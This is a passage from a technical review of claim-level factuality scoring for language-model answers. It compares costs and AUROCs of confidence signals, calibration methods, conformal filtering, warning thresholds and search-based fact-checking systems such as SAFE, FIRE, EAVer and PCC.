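The number of calls is also only a rough guide to price, because calls differ in length. Suppose a biography has 90 words, a claim 8, a question 10 and a short answer 5. Entailment then generates about 1,100 words (ten biographies and one list of claims). Question-based scoring makes 16 times as many calls but generates only about 1,200 words. If the model also writes 300 words of reasoning in each call, the totals become about 4,400 and 54,000. Reading the prompts adds to the price of both methods.

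Asking the model to judge its own claims takes less computation. Splitting the answer into claims and asking about all of them in one prompt takes 2 calls, while asking about each claim separately takes 26. If the provider returns token probabilities with the answer, computing sequence probability only requires splitting the answer and matching each claim to its tokens.

Vazhentsev and colleagues timed the methods that score each claim individually, using Ministral 8B on one GPU. The last column shows their average times multiplied by 25.

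| Method | Milliseconds per claim | Seconds for 25 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 30 | 0.8 |
| SAPLMA | 31 | 0.8 |
| INTRA | 56 | 1.4 |
| Stated verdict | 250 | 6.3 |
| CCP | 563 | 14.1 |

CCP is the slowest method in the table, at 14 seconds, although Fadeeva and colleagues measured an overhead of only 3% to 8%. They processed 100 biographies on two processors, whereas the later test handled one short claim at a time. Processing many claims together should therefore make CCP much faster.

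An entity probe needs no extra generation, only one additional pass through an open model if the answer comes from a closed one. Most of the work is in labelling the training data beforehand. Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled answers for their two main models, but 2,000 were enough for AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on three others when they trained adapters along with the probe. A service that used entailment with ten new answers would make 22,000 extra generations while scoring its first 2,000 answers. A probe therefore suits a service that handles many similar questions with an open-weight model, while resampling suits occasional use, closed models and subjects without labelled data.

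### The signals side by side

The AUROCs in the final table come from different texts, models and labels, so small differences between rows mean little. The entity probes have the highest AUROCs, but they classify names and dates in known positions, while most other rows cover whole claims. The most important comparison still missing is a test of probes against agreement between complete answers on the same claims.

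| Signal | Access | Training data | Extra cost for 25 claims | Best evidence (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | token probabilities | none | splitting and matching to tokens | 0.66–0.72 on claims from long answers, three small models; token probabilities rank worse after reasoning |
| Claim-response entailment | text only | none | 11 generations and 250 comparisons, or 6 and 125 with five new answers | 0.67–0.79, five models |
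| Questions about each claim | text only | none | 176 generations and 125 comparisons | 0.56–0.65, five models |
| Stated confidence | text only | none | 2 to 26 generations | 0.58–0.69, five models |
| P(True) with context | token probabilities | none | splitting and 25 short checks | 0.74–0.84, three small models from 2023 and 2024 |
| Entity probe | hidden states | 2,000 to 25,000 labelled answers | none during generation | 0.85–0.91 on entities, two Llama models |
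| Uncertainty head | attention weights and token probabilities | labelled claims from answers to 3,300 prompts | splitting and a small network | 0.71–0.74 on claims from long answers, one small model |

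## Turning scores into probabilities, warnings and deletions

Even a score that ranks claims well needs converting before anyone can read it as a probability. For example, the agreement score of 0.4 for Mara Ellison's medal is the share of answers that agree with the claim. Finding out how often claims with that score are true requires a set of labelled claims. In the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, claim-level scorers rarely had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between score and observed accuracy) below 0.1.

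### Mapping scores to probabilities

A developer can fit a mapping from scores to probabilities on labelled claims that were not used to build the scorer, then test the mapping on another labelled set. All claims from one answer should go into the same set, because errors within an answer tend to occur together.

Logistic scaling, also called Platt scaling, fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to turn a score $s$ into a probability $p$:

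$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,s$$

With $a = -1$ and $b = 4$, a score of 0.4 becomes a probability of 0.65. When $b$ is positive, higher scores get higher probabilities, so logistic scaling leaves the ranking unchanged. It needs few labels, but it fits badly if the true relation between score and probability has a different shape.

Binning groups claims with similar scores and uses the observed share of true claims in each group as that group's probability. For example, a developer with 200 labelled claims could put 40 in each of five bins. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the relationship between score and probability.

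| Raw score | True claims out of 40 | Binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 32 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The second bin has a higher share of true claims than the third, probably by chance. Isotonic regression doesn't allow the probability to fall as the score rises. It merges neighbouring bins that are in the wrong order and gives both their joint average, here (26 + 24)/80 = 0.625. It normally starts from individual claims instead of bins, so the data determine where the probability steps up. With few labels, some of those steps will reflect chance.

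Amit and colleagues compared three ways of mapping scores to probabilities on SALT. Binning gave the lowest ECE for both atoms and lines, but it also lowered the AUROC. It had a clear advantage on ECE because it was the only method that used the labels, while the other two just rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The study did not test logistic scaling or isotonic regression.

Ties are a likely cause of the lower AUROC. Binning gives a false claim scored 0.62 and a true one scored 0.78 the same probability, 0.80, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correct pair. In the table, 1,464 of the 8,704 pairs of a true and a false claim fall within a single bin. If the raw scores had put 60% of those pairs in the right order, binning would lower the AUROC by about 0.017. Binning can also reverse the order of claims, as it does here for scores of 0.35 and 0.45. Narrower bins create fewer ties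 but more reversals, because each bin's probability is based on fewer claims. Isotonic regression prevents reversals but still creates ties. A program can avoid both problems by sorting claims by their raw scores and using the mapped probabilities only for display.

*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) suggests that calibration is much easier to repair than ranking. Liu and Wu had two small models write biographies of 8,541 people and fitted the mappings on 80% of them. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for Llama 2 7B on the remaining 20%.

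| Score | Raw | After binning | After logistic scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across resampled answers | 0.475 | 0.169 | 0.152 |
| P(True) | 0.274 | 0.165 | 0.157 |
| Stated rating from 1 to 5 | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

The stated rating has the best Brier score before scaling, but agreement has the best one after logistic scaling. Someone who chose a scorer by its Brier score before scaling would therefore pick the wrong one. The scorers ranked in the same order after scaling for Mistral 7B.

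A mapping from scores to probabilities can be accurate on average but inaccurate for some kinds of subject. Liu and Wu checked 77 overlapping groups of people, defined by attributes such as sex. After they applied logistic scaling to Llama's agreement scores, the root-mean-square gap between probability and accuracy was about 0.015 overall but 0.24 in the worst group. Adding a term for each group to the regression reduced the worst gap to about 0.08.

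### Choosing a threshold for warnings

The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let $M$ be the cost of a missed error and $F$ the cost of a false alarm, such as the time a reader spends checking a true claim. For a claim with probability $p$ of being true, staying silent costs $(1-p)M$ on average and a warning costs $pF$. A warning is worthwhile when

$$p < \frac{M}{M+F}$$

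If a missed error is three times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag claims with a probability below 0.75. If we treat the scores in the first Ellison table as probabilities, it would flag the birth year (0.60), which is wrong, and the medal (0.55), which is correct. If missed errors and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the system would flag nothing and miss the wrong birth year.

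This formula works only with calibrated probabilities. With raw scores, a developer can try each possible threshold on labelled claims, add up the penalties and choose the threshold with the lowest total.

The precision of warnings, meaning the share of flagged claims that are false, also depends on the share of all claims that are false. Suppose a scorer flags 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

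| Share of claims that are false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 70 | 75% |
| 10% | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 2% | 14 | 98 | 13% |

The scorer has the same AUROC in every row, but a reader who finds that seven out of eight warnings are mistaken may well stop looking at them. As models become more accurate, a scorer must get better at separating true claims from false ones to keep its warnings equally precise.

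A change in accuracy also puts old probabilities out of date. If true claims and false claims each still receive the same spread of scores, a developer can correct the odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\text{new odds that a claim is true}}{\text{old odds that a claim is true}}$$

For example, if 70% of claims were true when the developer fitted the mapping and 95% are true now, the odds that a claim is true have risen from 2.33 to 19, so a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.92. But a new model will seldom keep the same spread of scores, so labelling some of its claims is safer.

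### Conformal factuality

Someone who wants to publish an answer may care less about the average cost per claim than about whether the answer contains any error at all. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the threshold so that, with a chosen probability, every claim left in an answer is true. Their method is an application of conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to set limits for new cases. With nine labelled answers and an error allowance $\alpha$ of 20%, it works as follows:

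1. In each of the nine answers, find the highest score of any false claim. Keeping only claims above that score would have removed every error from that answer. If an answer has no false claims, its value is 0.
2. Sort the nine values. Suppose they are 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85.
3. Compute the position of the threshold from the number of answers $n$. It is $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest value, 0.70.
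4. Split a new answer into claims, keep those that score above 0.70, and have a language model merge them into a text.

The Ellison reply would become "Mara Ellison was a chemist born in Halifax." The filter would remove the false birth year but also the true claim about the medal.

The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, whose score is unknown. If the new answer comes from the same source as the other nine, that score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. In that case it is no higher than the threshold, and the filter removes every false claim. This proof doesn't require the scores to be calibrated or even good, but with poor scores the threshold has to be very high.

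The number of labelled answers limits how strict the target can be. With nine answers, the smallest possible error allowance is 10%. An allowance of 5% requires at least 19 answers, because with fewer, the position in step 3 would be past the end of the list.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 hand-labelled outputs for each of three tasks. They scored each claim by how many of five new answers contained it. For biographies, the share of outputs without a false claim rose from less than a third to about 80% after the filter removed about half the claims. For questions from Google searches, the share rose by about 15 percentage points with a quarter of the claims removed. For mathematics, the gain was similar with only about a tenth removed. In one example, the filtered biography of the journalist Michael Valpy kept his newspaper work, books and teaching but omitted his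 date and place of birth.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to whole answers, on average. A target of 80% means about four in five filtered answers contain no false claim, not that each remaining claim has an 80% chance of being true. An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no errors.

The average is also taken over the different sets of answers the developer could have labelled, and the real success rate varies from set to set. Across sets of nine answers, it has a standard deviation of about 0.12 around 0.80, which falls to about 0.04 with 99 answers.

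The main assumption is that the labelled answers and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if the questions are drawn at random from one pool, but it may not if the labelled questions are from last year and the new one is from today. The language model that merges the remaining claims must also not add or drop any.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the labelled data used to set the threshold differ from the answers it is applied to. Their systems used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives reference text with the question. When they set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers by a small Qwen3 model, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. Replacing some true claims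 with plausible false ones lowered that share sharply. Including enough such false claims in the labelled data brought it back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

Even with matching data, strict targets left little useful text. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers are not empty and whether the remaining claims still answer the question. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines the trade-off between strict targets and useful text in systems that search several times before answering.

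### Thresholds that adapt to the question

A single threshold can meet its target error rate on average but miss it on obscure subjects. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that the error rate in filtered GPT-3.5 biographies varied with the number of views of the person's Wikipedia page. No method can guarantee a success rate for every individual question without strong assumptions, but a method can guarantee one for each of several groups. The paper's method makes the threshold depend on features of the question, so it keeps more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. The main biography tests allowed up to three false claims per answer, because the scores were too weak for a guarantee of no false claims to be useful.

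They also did the reverse, choosing roughly how much text to keep and reporting the resulting probability. For a medical question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% target removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63% target kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, they aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims. The reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed frequencies well. However, a claim counted as true if GPT-3.5 judged that a reference answer supported it, and language models had written many of the reference answers.

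Better scores also reduce the number of claims deleted. With the target fixed at 90%, a learned combination of four scores kept 39% of the medical claims on average, compared with 24% for agreement between answers alone.

Liu and Wu extended the guarantee to their 77 overlapping groups. With a single threshold, the success rate missed its target by up to 0.1 on average across the groups, even though it almost matched it overall. Using group information reduced these errors, but the improvement was much smaller than the one in calibration.

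Two methods from 2026 try to keep more true claims. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort the claims in an answer by score and multiply the scores, starting from the highest. For the Ellison claims, the running product is 0.95, 0.76, 0.46 and 0.25, so a threshold of 0.70 keeps the first two claims. When the scores are accurate and errors are independent, the product is the probability that all the claims kept so far are true. The guarantee doesn't depend on either condition, because labelled answers determine the threshold. The method combines scores from several language models and sets a separate threshold for each group of questions. Noh and colleagues report that it kept substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods. Small groups still get stricter thresholds because they contain fewer labelled answers.

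*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) predicts a suitable threshold from each question, rescales the scores by that prediction, and then applies the same threshold to all questions.

Deleting individual claims is riskier when they depend on each other. For example, removing a step from a mathematical argument can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning.

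### Deleting doubtful claims

Claims can be filtered without a guarantee. In their work on graph scoring, Jiang and colleagues proposed uncertainty-aware decoding, in which a program removes claims that score below a chosen threshold and a language model rewrites the answer from the remaining claims. If the claims already have scores, this takes only one more call to the model.

Bouchard and colleagues deleted different shares of the claims, starting with the lowest-scoring. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of true claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. The share rose for all five models on both sets of questions, and entailment scores generally produced the largest gains.

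The improvement has a high price in lost content. The table works out what those two percentages imply for 1,000 claims.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 720 | 280 |
| Kept | 450 | 50 |
| Deleted | 270 | 230 |

The filter removes 82% of the false claims but also 38% of the true ones, and more than half of the claims it removes are true. Although 90% of the remaining claims are true, this is a much weaker result than meeting a 90% conformal target, which applies to the whole answer.

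Applying one cut-off to all answers may also delete most of a biography of an obscure chemist but almost nothing from one of a famous chemist. Deleting a claim can also mislead readers, even if everything left is true. For example, if a reply says that a drug relieves pain and can cause dependence, deleting the second claim removes a risk that readers need to consider when deciding whether to take it.

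### Showing doubt to readers

Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered answer looks more certain than the original, so readers may rely on it too much even though it still contains errors. Deletion also hides the places where the model was unsure. Their open-source software therefore returns both the original and filtered answers, each claim's score and whether the filter kept it, and the overall confidence before and after filtering.

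Highlighting doubtful claims in the original text keeps the true ones available and shows readers where to check. But readers may assume that unmarked claims have been verified. In the example of 1,000 claims, highlighting the lower-scoring half instead of deleting it would leave 500 claims unmarked, 50 of them false, so the display should say that unmarked claims can be wrong. Highlighting half of an answer is also too much for most readers, which is a reason to set the threshold by the harm that errors would cause instead of marking a fixed share of claims.

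A label's wording should match what its number means. If a developer has mapped the scores to probabilities, a label such as "about 6 in 10 claims like this are true" is accurate for the birth year. Without that mapping, "3 of 5 new answers agree" is more accurate than "60% likely". The accuracy gains from filtering describe only the text, so they can't show whether readers would check a highlighted claim, ignore it or trust the rest too much. To find out, a developer would have to give users answers with known errors, with and without highlights, and count how many errors they catch and how many true claims they reject.

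## When to check a claim by retrieval

The scores described so far measure how strongly a language model favours a claim. Retrieval-based verification checks whether documents found by search support the claim. It can therefore catch errors that the model has firmly learned, such as a wrong birth year for Mara Ellison. But sources can be missing or mistaken, and searching for every claim takes time and money.

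### From a claim to a verdict

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used system of this kind. A language model first splits the answer into claims, and SAFE then checks each one separately. For the claim that Ellison won the Harrow Medal in 1978, it works as follows:

1. Query: the model writes a search query, such as "Mara Ellison Harrow Medal".
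2. Search: a search engine returns short excerpts from web pages.
3. Evidence: the program saves the excerpts, and the model uses them to write the next query. This repeats a fixed number of times, however easy the claim is.
4. Verdict: the model reads all the excerpts and decides whether they support the claim.

Newer systems are designed to avoid unnecessary searches. In *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024), the model gives a verdict straight away if it is confident enough. Otherwise it writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to give a verdict or search again, up to a set number of searches. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact also uses the model's confidence to settle some claims before searching.

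EAVer, a system by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (September 2026), also shares evidence between claims. It labels each claim with its subject and with high, medium or low confidence, then groups the claims by subject. If every claim in a group has high confidence, the model judges them all without searching. Otherwise it searches for the whole group and writes a short summary of the results, which it can use to judge each claim. For example, one page about Ellison might be enough to check her birth year, birthplace and medal.

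Zheng and colleagues trained small models to do all of this. Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the correct labels, wrote 1,447 example checks with live searches. The examples averaged about 13 claims and 2.2 searches each.

The table compares EAVer with other checkers on two test sets. The first resembles EAVer's training data, and the second, FaStFact-Bench, has human labels. "Accepted" is the share of unsupported claims that the checker labeled as supported.

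| Checker | Searches per answer | First set: macro-F1 | First set: accepted | FaStFact-Bench: macro-F1 | FaStFact-Bench: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 62.1% | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8% | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6% | 38.3% | 65.0% | 36.3% |
| EAVer with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 73.4% | 41.6% | 74.1% | 35.9% |
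| Qwen3-8B, untrained, no search | 0 | 49.5% | 89.2% | 54.3% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 65.1% | 68.8% | 72.2% | 42.1% |

EAVer has the highest macro-F1 on both sets and makes about a fifth as many searches as the system with the next fewest, but it still accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. More searching did not bring better verdicts here, since SAFE searches the most and has one of the lowest scores among the systems that search.

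The smaller differences are unreliable for two reasons. The test scores only claims that match one in the reference list, so a checker that splits answers differently is scored on fewer claims. SAFE and FIRE also have almost identical results on the first set, even though FIRE made about a third as many searches, so the similarity may be due to a copying error.

### What a check costs

The estimated cost of checking a claim depends heavily on the model and the price of a search. Xie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $0.02 per claim. Their own system checked 631 claims for $0.63 with GPT-4o mini, or about $0.001 each. With o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, the same claims cost $146, or about $0.23 each. The F1 for false claims differed little, at 0.67 with GPT-4o mini and 0.69 with o1-preview. At these rates, checking an answer with 25 claims would cost about 2.5 cents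 with GPT-4o mini and $5.80 with o1-preview.

Xie and colleagues paid about $0.001 per search, which implies that GPT-4o mini made only about two searches for every three claims. Stopping when two successive queries were nearly the same cut search costs by a third without lowering F1. Compared with other fact-checking systems, FIRE reduced search costs by a factor of 16.5 on average and language-model costs by a factor of 7.6.

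*VEX-Bench* (2026), which measures the work needed to check misinformation written by language models, assumes that each search costs 2.5 cents. That is about 24 times the other paper's price of roughly 0.1 cents, although both papers name the same search provider. At the higher price, searching accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of checking an article. Some cheap models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents that cost more than 20 cents to check. SAFE's 107 searches per answer would cost about 11 cents at the lower price and $2.67 at the higher one, while EAVer's searches would cost less than 8 cents per answer at either price.

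### Comparing search and confidence on the same claims

On the 100 hand-labelled claims generated by Vicuna 13B, claim-conditioned probability (CCP) had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for FActScore, which uses Wikipedia. Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that confidence scores can be a strong alternative to checking claims against an outside source.

This result is weak evidence. Only about 30 of the claims were false, so each AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.1, which is larger than the gap of 0.06. AUROC also favours CCP because its graded scores get credit for every pair of claims in the right order, while FActScore gives only a yes or a no, so many pairs tie. The biographies were of very famous people, who were covered extensively in the training data of even a 2023 model, and FActScore used the ChatGPT of that time to judge the evidence. Both the models that write answers and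 the models that check them have since changed.

The 2026 benchmark by Vazhentsev and colleagues covers far more claims. In its search condition, a small model received the top five excerpts from a Google search before stating its verdict. This raised the verdict's average AUROC from 0.720 to 0.775. The best small-model method without search, INTRA, scored 0.733. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 0.840 without search.

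Vazhentsev and colleagues found that checking a claim took 950 milliseconds with search and 56 with INTRA, a ratio they round to 20. The two methods tied at 0.69 in area under the precision-recall curve for finding false claims.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of claim. The next table gives AUROCs averaged over the three small models, and those for GPT-4.1 in the last column.

| Claims | With search | Same prompt, no search | INTRA | GPT-4.1, no search |
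|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Fact: claims in 25 languages, checked by experts | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| AVeriTeC: real-world claims by people | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| PopQA: short claims about entities | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Mistral's long answers | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| WildHallucinations: Llama's long answers | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Template sentences, three datasets | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

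Search helped most with claims written by people, where it raised the AUROC by 0.15 to 0.20. Part of this gain may come from fewer refusals rather than better knowledge, since without search the models refused to judge up to 58% of the claims in languages other than English. Fact-checkers had also published verdicts on many such claims, and a search may just find the verdict.

Search helped much less on claims from long answers, which matter most here. On the WildHallucinations claims, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with search (0.71) than without it (0.74), although the other two models improved. INTRA scored high on PopQA because it was trained on similar claims.

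GPT-4.1 without search did better than the small models with search on every dataset except X-Fact. For general-knowledge claims, using a larger checker may therefore help more than adding search. The benchmark did not test GPT-4.1 with search, so it doesn't show how much search would help a strong model.

### Where internal confidence fails

A model has no direct knowledge of events after its training. Its confidence in claims about them should be low, but often isn't. For *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 true claims about news from 2024 and 2025 that was too recent for the seven models they tested. All were claims that the models judged wrongly without evidence.

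The researchers asked each model for a verdict several times and counted it as confident if it gave the same one every time. GPT-4o mini was confidently wrong about 86% of these claims, Phi-4 about 95% and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 48%. The runs used low randomness, which makes agreement more likely, but checking for agreement would still have missed most of GPT-4o mini's mistakes. As a simple precaution, a system can search for any claim about events near or after the model's training cutoff, whatever the claim's confidence score.

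How well a confidence score works for claims about rare people and things depends on the signal used. When Vazhentsev and colleagues sorted the PopQA claims by popularity, sequence probability and perplexity failed on the rarest subjects, and sequence probability improved as subjects became better known. INTRA had the best results at every level of popularity. A rare subject may also have few web pages about it, so search sometimes can't settle a claim with a low score.

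Widely repeated falsehoods are harder to detect. Fadeeva and colleagues list false training data as a limit of their method, and search can also fail if the most prominent pages repeat the falsehood. Checking where each page got its information helps, because ten websites that copied one biography are only one source.

### Where retrieval fails

Retrieval can fail because the evidence is missing, wrong or misread. Missing evidence is easy to overlook in published results. Two of the four datasets that Xie and colleagues used labeled claims "not supported" when the evidence neither confirmed nor refuted them. The researchers removed those claims, so their accuracy figures leave out many of the hardest cases. A practical system needs a third verdict for these claims, such as "no evidence found".

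Sun and colleagues tested how models respond to wrong evidence, using claims from public fact-checking datasets. They first asked each model for a verdict without evidence. If that verdict was right, they showed the model false evidence, which GPT-4o had produced by changing names or reversing the meaning of real evidence. If it was wrong, they showed the model accurate evidence. The table gives the share of cases in which the model's final verdict was right. The last column covers the recent news claims, for which models also saw accurate evidence.

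| Model | Right at first, then false evidence | Wrong at first, then accurate evidence | Recent news, accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 52% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 32% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 27% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 34% | 97% |

No model did well in all three columns. Llama 3 8B accepted almost all the accurate evidence about recent news, but false evidence misled it in more than two-thirds of cases. Qwen3-32B was right about 88% of the older claims before it saw any evidence, the best of the seven, but false evidence reduced this to 45%. A checker's accuracy without evidence is therefore a poor predictor of how it will treat search results.

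The first column describes an artificial situation because all the evidence the model saw was false, whereas a real search would often return some accurate pages. A checker should usually follow the evidence. The second column is more worrying for ordinary use because, even with accurate evidence, most of the models left more than half of their errors uncorrected. Confident errors were the most resistant. Accurate evidence changed 25% to 44% of the wrong verdicts that a model had given every time, compared with 27% to 67% of less stable errors.

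Sun and colleagues also tried a rule that follows the evidence unless the model's verdict is clearly more stable without it. The rule's accuracy was 57% to 63% when half the evidence was false. This was the best or close to the best result for most models, but low for a yes-or-no task.

Checkers also misread evidence they have already found. For a second stage of EAVer's training, Zheng and colleagues collected 794 checks in which the search results were sufficient but the model reached at least one wrong verdict. It had accepted some false claims and rejected some true ones, and more searching would not have corrected those mistakes.

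### Searching only for doubtful claims

Because search is slow and confidence scores are comparatively cheap, a system can use the scores to decide which claims to search for. This is called routing. Suppose an answer has 25 claims, 5 of them false, and a scorer flags 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, roughly what the best entity probes achieved. It sends

$$0.7 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 20 = 5.5$$

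claims to search on average. This saves 78% of the searches, but the system can catch at most 3.5 of the 5 errors, however good the search is, because it never checks the other 1.5.

An imperfect checker catches fewer false claims. The next table assumes that the checker catches 64% of the false claims it sees, as EAVer did on FaStFact-Bench, and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones, which is an invented rate. It also assumes that the scorer's and the checker's mistakes are independent.

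| | Search for every claim | Search for flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims searched | 25 | 5.5 |
| Errors caught | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| True claims wrongly rejected | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Routing misses one more error per answer than searching for every claim, but it keeps most of the true claims away from the checker, which could wrongly reject them. Under these assumptions, about 92% of the claims rejected with routing are false, compared with 62% without it.

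The threshold for searching depends on the price. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, $r$ the share of false claims that a check catches, $M$ the cost of a missed error and $S$ the cost of a check. Leaving aside wrongly rejected claims, a check is worthwhile when $(1-p)\,r\,M > S$, or

$$p < 1 - \frac{S}{rM}$$

With $r = 0.64$ and a missed error valued at 10 cents, a check that costs 2.5 cents is worthwhile when a claim's probability of being correct is below 0.61. For the Ellison reply, the system would search for the birth year (0.60) and the medal (0.55). If a check costs 0.1 cents, the threshold rises to 0.98, and the system would search for all four claims. At that price, routing is useful mainly for saving time and avoiding wrongful rejections.

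### Routing by certainty and consistency

FIRE relies on the model's own judgement of whether it is confident, which is often too favourable. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, replace it with two measurements, a method they call PCC. The first is certainty. The model judges the claim, and a program adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true" ($p_T$) and all that mean "false" ($p_F$):

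$$\text{certainty} = |p_T - p_F|$$

With $p_T = 0.70$ and $p_F = 0.20$, certainty is 0.50. The one exception is that the program sets certainty to 1 if the two most probable tokens express the same verdict. This can exaggerate certainty. For example, if "True" has a probability of 0.30, "true" 0.25, "False" 0.24 and "false" 0.20, the totals are 0.55 for true and 0.44 for false, but the program sets certainty to 1.

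The second measurement is consistency. The model writes several explanations that assume the claim is true and several that assume it is false. An entailment model then estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and consistency is one minus the average contradiction. In the paper's example, a model that has learned Australia's capital will output Canberra, not Sydney, under either assumption.

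The two measurements determine what the system does:

| Certainty | Consistency | Action |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | answer without searching |
| high | low | search for the points on which the explanations contradict each other |
| low | high | have the model identify what it doesn't know, then search for that |
| low | low | search repeatedly, reviewing the evidence after each search |

The combined measure was better calibrated than the models' stated confidence. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from 0.235 to 0.129. The next table gives the F1 for false claims with GPT-4o. FELM-WK covers world knowledge, and HoVer contains claims that require several facts.

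| System | SciFact | FELM-WK | HoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| FIRE | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| PCC | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

PCC did best on all three, except that with GPT-4o mini it scored slightly below FIRE on SciFact's false claims (0.55 against 0.57). Its advantage was largest with an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it scored 0.66 on FELM-WK and FIRE scored 0.23.

Matching the type of search to the type of doubt also seems to help, at least in the second row of the list of actions, where targeted searches beat repeated general searches on all three datasets by 0.02 to 0.12 in macro-F1. The evidence for the third row is unclear because the paper's text and table contradict each other about which kind of search did better on two of the datasets.

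PCC can require many model calls. With three explanations on each side, 25 claims would require 150 explanations and 25 verdicts, which could easily use more resources than the searches it avoids. PCC also needs token probabilities. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood may be certain and consistent, in which case the system answers without searching. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave the same wrong verdict every time for 34% of the claims from fact-checking datasets, so a router based on agreement between verdicts would have skipped retrieval for all of those claims.

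### When routing cannot improve accuracy

Choosing when to search can be more accurate than always searching only if the model is sometimes right where search goes wrong. Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, found almost no such cases in one common setting. They used questions about scientific and encyclopedic documents, and each question was written from the passage that contained its answer. For each question, a routing policy chose whether to answer from the model's memory, answer from retrieved passages, or decline to answer. Confidence in the answer from memory was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The researchers set the criteria for success before running the tests.

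The policy failed, with lower accuracy than always using retrieval when it had to answer every question. Its accuracy was 0.684 compared with 0.806 on the scientific documents, and 0.746 compared with 0.814 on the encyclopedic documents. It failed again when the researchers corrected a fault in one of the prompts and repeated the test.

Perfectly choosing between the model's answer from memory and its answer with retrieval would have gained almost nothing over always using retrieval. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, retrieval alone reached 99.3% to 99.8% of the accuracy that a perfect choice would have given. Memory was right and retrieval wrong on only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions. Memory alone answered 6% to 8% of questions correctly, and it did no better on those where the search had failed to rank the right passage near the top.

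Every answer was in the documents, which strongly favoured retrieval, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether routing helps where retrieval is weaker. They tested only confidence derived from token probabilities, not resampling or trained probes. For claims from general answers, Llama did slightly better on WildHallucinations without search, which suggests that a model's memory can sometimes correct a bad search.

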